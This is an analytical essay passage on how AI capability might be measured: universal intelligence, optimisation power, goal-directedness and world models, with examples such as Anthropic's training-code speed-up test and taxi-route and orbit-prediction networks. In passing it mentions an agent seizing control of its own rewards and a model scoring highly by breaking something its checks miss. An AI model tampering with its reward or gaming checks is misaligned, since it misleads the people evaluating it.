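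They also suggest approximating the measure by generating random programs, using each one as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by the program's length. Counting a program's running time as well as its length would give a version of complexity that a computer can calculate. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is still not straightforward.

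José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an older, related test, does use a computable measure of complexity. People or machines taking it have to continue sequences of letters. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (the answer is g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter say that the test gave reasonable results with people, but object that the solver only has to predict, not act.

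Another objection is that the formula ignores computing time and memory. An impossibly large table of stored answers would score as well as a clever algorithm that took the same actions. Legg and Hutter accept this, and argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score arbitrarily close to AIXI by memorising enough of AIXI's early moves. Chollet's formula gives no credit to a system whose developers wrote in the whole solution, so a machine can score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure and get nothing on his. The two measures are closer in how they treat experience, because an agent that learns slowly also loses score on Legg and Hutter's measure by missing rewards while it learns.

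Ignoring how much computation a system needs is reasonable in a definition of an ideal, but it makes the measure a poor guide to what a real system can do in limited time. No computer could run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, since a computer could only approach its choices in the limit.

Some people also object to reducing intelligence to the pursuit of reward. Legg and Hutter answer that a reward can stand for almost any goal, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, and that understanding or creativity matters to their measure only if it affects performance. They admit that rewards don't come from the universe itself, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to judge the agent's situation. The system would have to be separate because an agent that controlled its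 rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. Their answer works well enough for measuring capability, but a low score doesn't show whether the agent was unable to earn the reward or was doing something else.

### No free lunch

Some critics argue that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, which covers methods of searching for the best option. It implies that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average. Similar results exist for prediction.

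Suppose a machine prints three digits, each 0 or 1, and a player sees the first two and guesses the third. There are eight possible sequences. A player who always repeats the second digit is right for four of them (000, 011, 100 and 111), and a player who always guesses the opposite is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another.

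Now suppose that 000 and 111 each come up a quarter of the time and the other six sequences share the remaining half equally. The first player is then right two-thirds of the time, and the second only one-third. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this case because the sequences are no longer equally likely. Legg and Hutter likewise reply that the standard theorems don't apply to their formula, because it doesn't weight environments equally.

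Weighting all environments equally doesn't match the world either. Among all strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, fewer than one in a million have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself, so nearly all the weight in an equal average falls on noise. If the problems people face were like that, no language model could consistently beat another on new questions, but some plainly do.

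But this reply doesn't show that Legg and Hutter's weights are the right ones, since problems can be weighted unequally in countless ways. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving system, which starts with a good deal of knowledge about its surroundings, would do much better on the road but worse in environments unrelated to driving. Which of the two is more capable depends on how much of the task distribution is driving.

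### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Two leading AI researchers argued publicly about this in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, appeared on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in *EP20* (2025), released on 15 December. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports him saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of moves.

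LeCun also made this argument in a talk at Columbia University. According to Columbia Engineering, he said that all the problems we can imagine are problems we can imagine. He presumably meant that our abilities look broad to us because we never think of most of the problems we can't solve.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems. He thought it amazing that people invented chess at all, and that Magnus Carlsen plays it so well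 with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

If "general" means equally good at every conceivable problem, LeCun is right that people aren't general, but nothing else could be either. His more interesting claim is that people are good at only a small fraction of the problems worth solving. Chess is weak evidence for this. To show it, we would need a much longer list of problems worth solving, chosen for some reason other than people being bad at them.

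Hassabis's theoretical standard, by contrast, excludes too little. An old laptop with unlimited storage could also run any learning program, given enough time. Real systems are short of time, memory and data, so a standard that assumes plenty of all three can't rank them. His point about people inventing chess, science and aircraft is better evidence, because it concerns what brains have done with limited resources.

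In 2007, Hutter and Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, wondered whether people would score very highly on universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

The argument made little difference to how the two men judged existing AI systems. A few weeks later at Davos, both said that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). LeCun has since also used a standard close to Chollet's. The Decoder reports his view that real intelligence appears in solving new problems without prior training.

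### General over which tasks?

Both men could state their claims more precisely with Dhar and colleagues' notation, in which Q is the task distribution and f(M, t) is the expected success of system M at task t. "General" could reasonably mean breadth, the share of Q's weight on tasks where f(M, t) reaches some minimum c.

Suppose Q consists of ten kinds of office work with equal weights. System A succeeds 95% of the time at six of them and 20% of the time at the other four, while system B succeeds 65% of the time at all ten. Both average 65%. If the minimum acceptable success rate is 60%, B covers all ten kinds of work and A covers six. If the minimum is 90%, A still covers six and B covers none. Which system is more general therefore depends on the minimum success rate as well as on the tasks.

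People often also use "general" to mean that a system can cope when the tasks change. Legg and Hutter observed that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. A tester can measure this by choosing a second, wider distribution of tasks, such as chess with a hundred different rule changes, and seeing how far the system's success falls and how much practice it needs to recover.

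The choice of Q can also determine in advance how general people seem. If Q consists of existing jobs, people will look very general, because employers don't create jobs that nobody can do. That makes it a sensible choice for testing whether AI could do people's work, but a poor one for measuring how specialised the human mind is.

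## Can the strength of optimisation be measured?

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence adds up an agent's success across every computable environment. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already used the phrase for a measure that is easier to calculate. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts from a single outcome and asks how likely chance was to produce one at least as good.

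### Counting in bits

The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes, ranked by how much the system prefers them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, and divide by the total number. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

If a system achieves the 8th best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the share of outcomes at least that good is 1/128, so its optimisation power is 7 bits. Each extra bit means the share is half as large. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities soon become very small. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

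Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so in practice the share has to be a probability. If there was a one in four chance that one of the top eight outcomes would happen anyway, reaching one of them counts as only 2 bits of optimisation.

The number of bits depends on how small the target is, but a smaller target can be easier to hit. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that involve writing 10 million binary digits. In the first, neighbouring digits must differ. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but a beginner could write a program for the first task and would struggle with the second. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try strings at random, and that people find it easy because they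 see the pattern at once. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that bits are a poor way to compare achievements at different tasks.

Because the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, it can also give the worse of two plans a higher score. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the system. Plan A always leads to the outcome worth 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so A scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. Plan B leads to the best outcome half the time and the worst outcome the other half. These score 1.58 and 0 bits, so B averages 0.79 bits. B scores higher even though its average value is 2 and A's is 3.

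*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers using the values themselves. It measures every value from the worst outcome on the list, and asks what share of the expected value comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But then the worst outcome affects the score even if it can't happen. In the same example, reaching the best outcome scores 0.81 bits, and adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 changes this to 1.58. (The post says that such an addition would lower the score. By its own definition the score rises here, to almost exactly what the ranking alone would give.)

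The same researchers later proved a more general result about measures that meet four conditions. The measure must not depend on the units of value, must rise whenever a plan's expected value rises, must be zero when the expected value hasn't changed, and must give a plan the average of its outcomes' scores. Any continuous measure that meets these conditions is the gain in expected value, expressed in some chosen unit. Measuring optimisation in bits therefore seems to require giving up one of the conditions.

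### Dividing by resources

Replying to Yudkowsky's post, Hanson objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could then bring about far more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence isn't just a number of bits. He defined it as efficient optimisation across many domains, and suggested measuring it by dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring intelligence by memory, processing power and the bandwidth of a system's senses. Yudkowsky thought this counted hardware in a system's favour when it should count against it, because a system that needs less hardware to get the same result is more intelligent.

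But dividing bits of optimisation by the resources used can give the same program a lower score when it runs for longer. A program that tries options blindly and keeps the best will typically reach about 10 bits after 1,000 tries and about 11 after 2,000, so its bits per try nearly halve. The ratio is therefore useful mainly for comparing systems that use similar amounts of resources. It also requires choosing which resource to count, as Chollet's efficiency does, and finding a way to combine results from different domains.

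### Everything optimises something

All of this assumes that we know what the system prefers. If we choose its goal after seeing the result, anything can get a perfect score. If we toss a coin 30 times and then say its goal was to produce exactly the sequence we got, the coin has achieved the best of more than a billion possible outcomes, which is worth 30 bits. A rock is likewise a perfect optimiser if we say its goal is to lie where it is. When goals are chosen this way, the claim that strong optimisers get what they want is as trivial as defining intelligence as whatever produces success.

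Yudkowsky, who raised the coin example himself, answers that attributing a goal to something should shorten the description of what it does. Specifying a random sequence of 30 tosses as a goal takes about 30 bits, as many as the goal then saves. For a coin that always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" is much shorter than a list of the tosses, but "it always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't mention a goal. Attributing a goal becomes useful when an observer can predict the outcome better than the steps leading to it, as when a weak chess player expects Kasparov to win but can't predict his moves.

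He also recommends using some of the evidence to infer the goal and the system's power, and then predicting the rest. This is a good rule, because a goal invented to fit the first 30 tosses won't help predict the next 30. It is much harder to apply to a complicated system, where people may disagree about how long a description of the goal should be.

### Fixing the goal and the default

The simplest fix is to name the goal before the system acts, as benchmark designers do. This rules out the coin, which has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a sequence chosen in advance, but not the rock, because anyone can predict that a rock will stay where it is and name that as the goal.

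The rock loses its score once we compare it with a default course of events. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution, meaning the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Optimisation power is then −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. The rock would have stayed put anyway, so it scores about 0 bits. A default doesn't help with the coin if we choose the goal afterwards, since any particular sequence had a tiny probability beforehand. So a tester needs to use a default and also choose the goal in advance. Together, these steps seem to solve the problem whenever the tester can set the goal.

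A commenter on the post complained that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score depends heavily on the surroundings. Comparing AI systems raises the same difficulty. Suppose a chess program beats a master. If the default is a club player who would win one such game in 100, the victory scores 6.6 bits. If the default is last year's program, which would have won half the time, the victory scores 1 bit. If the default is random moves, the score is huge. None of these defaults is wrong, but people who use different ones can't compare their results.

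### Reaching the target despite disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) looks instead at what happens when somebody interferes with a system while it is running. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly nudging it in whichever direction brings its square closer to 2. If someone overwrites the guess with another number partway through, the program still ends up at about 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

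Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from a broad range of starting conditions to a much smaller set of target conditions, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. This excludes many of the goals that people could invent afterwards:

- Moving billiard balls eventually come to rest in some arrangement, but if someone moves one of them while they are still rolling, they will probably stop in a different arrangement.
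- A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, an example that Daniel Filan raised against other definitions. Flint excludes it because the target is no smaller than the starting range, and a water molecule that gets out doesn't tend to go back in.
- A tree counts as an optimising system, because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch and can even regrow from a stump.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts as optimisation, since it gets there from anywhere on the slopes. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A wall across the valley will stop the ball, but a robot built to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Adding the robot therefore makes the system more robust.

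It is harder to say how much more robust the robot is than gravity alone. The robot can get the ball past walls that would stop it from rolling, but changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Measuring robustness with one number requires deciding how much each kind of disturbance counts, much as an evaluator has to choose a task distribution.

Flint also applies his definition to whole systems and declines to say which part does the optimising. Filan had asked whether a person's liver optimises their income, since they would earn nothing without it. Flint thinks this is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He may be right about the liver, but people who compare AI models want to know what the model contributes. They can find out by swapping one model for another while keeping the harness, tools and disturbances the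 same.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that "optimisation" covers two different things, selection and control. In selection, a process generates many options, gets a score for each one, and outputs the best it has found. Because the options and the scoring rule are explicit, an observer can compare the output with a randomly chosen option and has little room to invent a goal afterwards.

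Control, as in a thermostat, a plant or a heat-seeking missile, differs from selection because there is only one attempt. The missile can't fly one path and then go back to try another. To measure how strongly it optimises, an observer has to imagine the paths it didn't take and choose a baseline, and may also have to infer the goal. Demski says that measuring selection is fairly objective and measuring control is very subjective, though he admits that he has no precise definition of the distinction.

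A chess program does both. It selects among the moves it considers, but it can't take back a move once it has played it in the game. It might be very good at finding moves that its evaluation rates highly and still lose because the evaluation is poor. The two kinds of optimisation therefore need separate measurements. An AI agent that rewrites a program and times each version is mostly doing selection, while one that negotiates a contract gets a single attempt. A high score on the first kind of task is weak evidence of ability at the second.

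### Inferring a goal from behaviour

When nobody knows the system's goal, a tester can try to infer it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The measure first assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but may be more or less competent at getting it. For each level of success, it takes the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. It then picks the level that best predicts what the mouse does, and calculates how much better this prediction is than assuming that the mouse moves at random:

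score = average log-probability of the mouse's choices under the best prediction − log(1/2).

With natural logarithms, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69, or 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested simulated agents on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agents had to reach one corner without going over a cliff, and wind sometimes blew them off course. The more often an agent moved at random, the lower it scored. In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and used agents that played perfectly. Scores for the intended goal fell as it became easier, because success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But scores stayed high when the goal was inferred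 from the agents' behaviour. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so their behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

The measure avoids the triviality problem by restricting what the goal can be about. If the goal could be about the system's own actions, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. Whoever applies the measure has to choose which effects on the world to look at, and if they leave out the one the system is optimising for, the score may be misleadingly low.

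The result measures the evidence that a system has a goal, not how capable the system is. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so ten choices between two options can yield 6.9 however easy they are.

### Hanson's complaint about abstractions

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in late 2008 and disagreed about, among other things, whether optimisation power was a useful concept. Hanson argued that new abstractions are easy to invent, and that we find out which ones work by testing them on familiar cases, where there is plenty of data. Economists had tested their concepts of growth and innovation this way, but nobody had done so with optimisation power, so he didn't trust it as a guide to something as unfamiliar as advanced AI.

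Yudkowsky replied that he did try to use concepts that could be checked against the past, including the history of natural selection and of human brains. But he thought many different abstractions could fit the past, especially when the subject is complicated. Economists had tested their concepts only in a world where the brains doing the research stayed much the same, and a self-improving machine would change that.

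Yudkowsky's reply gives good reason to doubt that economic models would still hold, but no reason to trust optimisation power instead. He concedes in his 2008 post that nobody will be able to calculate the exact number of bits for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with, as people do with exact probability calculations that they can't carry out. That is a reasonable use for a definition, but it can't provide the track record that Hanson asked for. That would require measuring several systems' optimisation power on some tasks and showing that it predicts their performance on other tasks better than ordinary scores do.

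### Anthropic's training-code task

People can measure success at a well-defined optimisation task without calculating bits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test that the company runs on each model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model. Its job is to cut the running time as far as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

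The test avoids most of the problems with measuring optimisation. Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, so nobody can choose a flattering goal afterwards. The default is the speed of the original code, which would not change if the model did nothing. The task is close to pure selection, since the model can time each version and discard the bad ones. The results are good evidence that Anthropic's newer models are much better at this task, although the company was testing its own products.

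A 52-fold speed-up can't be converted into bits, because nobody knows how likely each speed-up would be by default. It also depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, so comparing it with a speed-up on different code isn't very informative. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because the starting point was the same. But when a test is reused, later models may have learned from similar exercises in training.

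Anthropic says that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up, and calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research. On speed-up alone, the comparison strongly favours Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month. To calculate Yudkowsky's ratio, we would also need to know how much computing time and money each side used. A model might be more intelligent than its predecessor by his definition, or it might just have tried many more versions of the code.

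The test also doesn't measure how well a model chooses goals. People at Anthropic decided that this code was worth speeding up and chose the checks that would show whether it still worked. If the checks missed something important, a model could get a high score by breaking it. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research.

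## Does a more capable system have a better model of the world?

Optimisation power describes what a system brings about but not how. A common explanation for a system's success is that it has a good world model, which lets it predict how its environment will change. If so, two systems could be compared by comparing their models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected this explanation in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently without an internal one if it keeps observing its surroundings and reacting to them. Both views have gained some support since then, though the answer depends largely on what counts as a model.

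### What people mean by a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for models of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Most disputes about whether an AI system has a world model are about one of three abilities: predicting data, keeping track of the environment, and predicting the effects of different actions.

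Someone with a barometer could have a model of the weather in any of three senses. If she has noticed that rain tends to follow when the needle drops, she can predict the weather. If she goes indoors and keeps a running estimate of how close the storm is, she has an internal state that tracks her environment. If she knows that pushing the needle back up won't keep the rain away, she knows something about the effects of actions. Studying years of needle readings and rainfall records would make her a good forecaster, but it wouldn't necessarily teach her that moving the needle has no effect on the rain.

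Researchers who look for a representation of a game board or a street position inside a neural network are testing whether the network tracks its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses "world model" only for knowledge of the likely results of each action, because an agent can use that knowledge to plan.

### Prediction error in bits

Prediction is the easiest of these abilities to measure. If a forecaster gave the outcome that actually happened a probability of p, then

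prediction error = −log₂ p bits.

An outcome with a forecast probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits.

Suppose a forecaster gives sun a probability of 1/2 every day, cloud 1/4, and rain and snow 1/8 each. She wants to send a friend the day's weather in as few zeros and ones as possible, so she writes 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. The length of each message in bits equals the prediction error for that weather. If her probabilities match the local climate, she needs 1.75 bits per day on average. With no forecast, she would use four 2-bit messages. If she moves to a town where half the days are snowy, a quarter rainy, and an eighth each cloudy and sunny, the same code takes an average of 2.625 bits per day, which is worse than having no forecast.

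A program that predicts the next symbol in a file well can compress the file into few bits, and anyone with the same program can rebuild the original. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text more accurately, so a researcher can compare two models by counting how many bits each would need to store the same new document.

But the total counts every bit equally. A model could save many bits on a novel by learning the author's favourite adjectives while losing track of which characters are in the room. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives an example based on the game Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns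 are rarely full. If the players chose at random among the open columns, the program would also need barely more bits to encode the moves than one with perfect knowledge of the board.

### The good regulator theorem

Some theorists have tried to prove that success requires a model. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator keeps something else under control, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

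Suppose a thermostat detects whether a room is cold, comfortable or hot, and can heat it, cool it or do nothing. Conant and Ashby count it as successful if it makes the resulting temperature as predictable as possible. If it sometimes heats a cold room and sometimes does nothing, and these lead to different temperatures, it could make the temperature more predictable by always doing the same one. If they lead to the same temperature, alternating between them is needlessly complicated. The simplest of the best thermostats therefore always responds to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the room because the room's state determines its action.

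John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that this is hardly what anyone means by a model. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system directly, so it does not have to infer it. A device that repeats its input would count as a model of a very complicated system. Richens and colleagues add that a regulator could do the same thing in every state and still count. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial. These criticisms seem right, and the theorem gives little reason to expect a successful AI system to contain anything like a map or a simulation.

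Wentworth also proves a stronger result under different conditions. For example, suppose a courier hears the traffic report in the morning and only later learns where to deliver a parcel. If every parcel goes to the same address, she can remember "take the bridge" and forget the rest. If her employer might send her anywhere, she has to remember how likely each road is to be blocked, because any of those probabilities might affect which route she should take.

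His theorem applies when the regulator makes the best possible decisions, receives information in stages, and stores as little as it can between them. The later information must also determine which task the regulator faces, and the possible tasks must be varied enough that any difference in what it should believe would affect how it should act in at least one of them. What it stores must then be equivalent to the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the possible states of the system. Real AI systems are never perfect and may store more than they need, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But it gives a plausible reason why having to handle many different tasks would push an AI system towards building a model, while having to do only one might not.

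### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that keeps making good decisions through a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, however its developers trained it. Suppose an agent uses a barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella. It only needs to know that a low needle goes with rain, until somebody jams the needle. To cope with enough changes like this, the agent needs to know that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, and that the needle affects neither.

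Richens and colleagues consider an agent that faces new goals in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, and every state can be reached from every other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between two such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so with δ at 10% it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would.

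The proof shows how to work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. In a simple illustration, pulling a lever sometimes releases a ball, and a researcher wants to know how often. She lets the agent choose between two goals, getting at most k balls from 50 pulls or getting more than k, and its first move shows which it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.7, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 45. It will switch at about 35, and 35/50 is 0.7. An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little early or late, so the estimate has some error. For a transition with probability P, the error is at most

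√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of one half, this gives:

| Steps in the longest goal | Maximum error if δ is 10% | Maximum error if δ is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent that can handle very long goals must therefore encode accurate information about its environment, even if it usually fails. It can still be badly wrong about rare events. With 101 steps and a 10% failure rate, the estimate of a 0.001 probability could be off by nearly 0.005, about five times the true value.

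An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need an accurate model of the world. Suppose it has to choose between two buttons and wants a light to come on immediately. It presses the first if that is more likely to work, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.21 and 0.2, so its choice shows which probability is higher but not the value of either. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on one-step goals puts no useful limit on what the probabilities might be. Behaviour on goals with many steps reveals more because the agent has to judge how often something will happen.

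They also tested the method on a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and now requires the agent to handle only goals that combine two different subgoals.

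This is much better evidence for world models than Conant and Ashby's theorem, because the researcher can use what they recover to predict what each action will do. But Richens and colleagues say that the information is in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and that the agent may not use it to plan. An enormous table listing the right choice for every goal would satisfy their theorem too. The result also doesn't show that the better of two agents has the better model, since it only limits how large the error can be. One agent might have an excellent model and plan badly with it.

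### Street maps from taxi routes

Researchers have also looked for world models in trained networks. In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained networks similar to the language model GPT-2 on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, using pick-up and drop-off points from real taxi rides. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network was trained only on shortest routes, and another on random walks through the streets. Both learned to predict the next turn without being given a map.

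The shortest-route network found the shortest path between new pairs of places 97% of the time. To test whether it had learned the map, the researchers compared two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. A network that has learned the map should allow the same onward routes after both. They also tested whether the network could tell different positions apart, and whether it could recover from a detour when they replaced its chosen turn with another legal one.

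| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a legal next turn | about 100% | about 100% |
| A simple probe can read its current intersection from its internal activity | 91% | 99% |
| Score for allowing the same onward routes from the same position (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score for telling different positions apart (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
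| Completes a valid route with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Completes a valid route with a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |

When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk network's routes, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, looked much closer to the real one than the network's map did, so the network's errors weren't just occasional random mistakes.

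The test may be slightly unfair to the shortest-route network, which had no need to learn about legal turns that no efficient driver takes, but scores lower at telling positions apart if it ignores them. That doesn't explain why the random-walk network failed to treat many equivalent routes alike, since it was trained on all sorts of routes. Yet that network still completed 74% of routes even when each turn had a 75% chance of a detour, so its incoherent model was good enough for most driving.

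### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The same law accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

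The researchers then trained the network a little further, on a small number of correct answers, to predict the force on each planet. A system that already represents masses and distances should need few examples, since the force is a simple function of them, but the network did badly. When the researchers used a program to find the formula that best described its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass, and did not include distance. When they ran the same program on the answers of a simple method that was given the masses and distances directly, they got Newton's law all five times.

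Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a collection of shortcuts. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. In a simplified version of the task, halving the number of bins cut the error in the learned coordinates by about 60%.

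Liu and colleagues instead gave the network ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small mistakes wouldn't build up. With a long record of past positions, it learned to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. When they gave it only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. A planet's last two positions show where it is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to predict its next position using Newton's law. The short record therefore favours calculating the force.

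This shows that the first network's failure wasn't due to a general limit of this type of network. It doesn't show that networks will find physical laws unaided, since the researchers already knew that recent positions were enough. The comparison also shows a problem with measuring understanding by prediction. Kepler's approach and Newton's both predict orbits well, so we can't tell from prediction error on orbits which one a network has learned.

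### Tests that change the environment

A tester can check whether a system knows an environment by changing that environment. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares this knowledge to knowing your own kitchen. Someone who knows their kitchen can guess how far the food in a covered pot has cooked, notice that the knives have moved to another drawer, and plan the steps of a recipe.

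The benchmark has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, making 129 tasks in all. The player first explores a world with no goal or reward, and can restart it as often as they like. The player must then fill in a hidden part of a scene, spot when the rules change, or reach a target arrangement. Players know in advance which kind of task is coming but not its details. The score depends only on what they do, so people and machines can take the same test, and scoring requires no assumptions about what a world model looks like internally.

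The 517 human participants did much better than the five leading AI models tested. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs. The gap may well have narrowed since 2025, since scores rose quickly on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar grid worlds. The design is still useful because it detects a system that has memorised what usually happens, as the Manhattan detours did, and adds questions that no record of past events would answer.

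### Where the proxy misleads

The orbit network shows that a system can predict well using shortcuts. A system can also have relevant knowledge and fail to recognise when it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the size of the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt didn't mention force and described the numbers only as "outcomes".

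A test of world models can also miss knowledge that matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games of Othello, then tested whether it treated sequences of moves as equivalent when they led to the same board and as different when they led to different boards. It scored no better on either measure than an untrained network with the same design. But it had evidently learned something useful about Othello, because when they then trained both networks to judge which player had more pieces on the board, it was right 96% of the time and the other only 75%.

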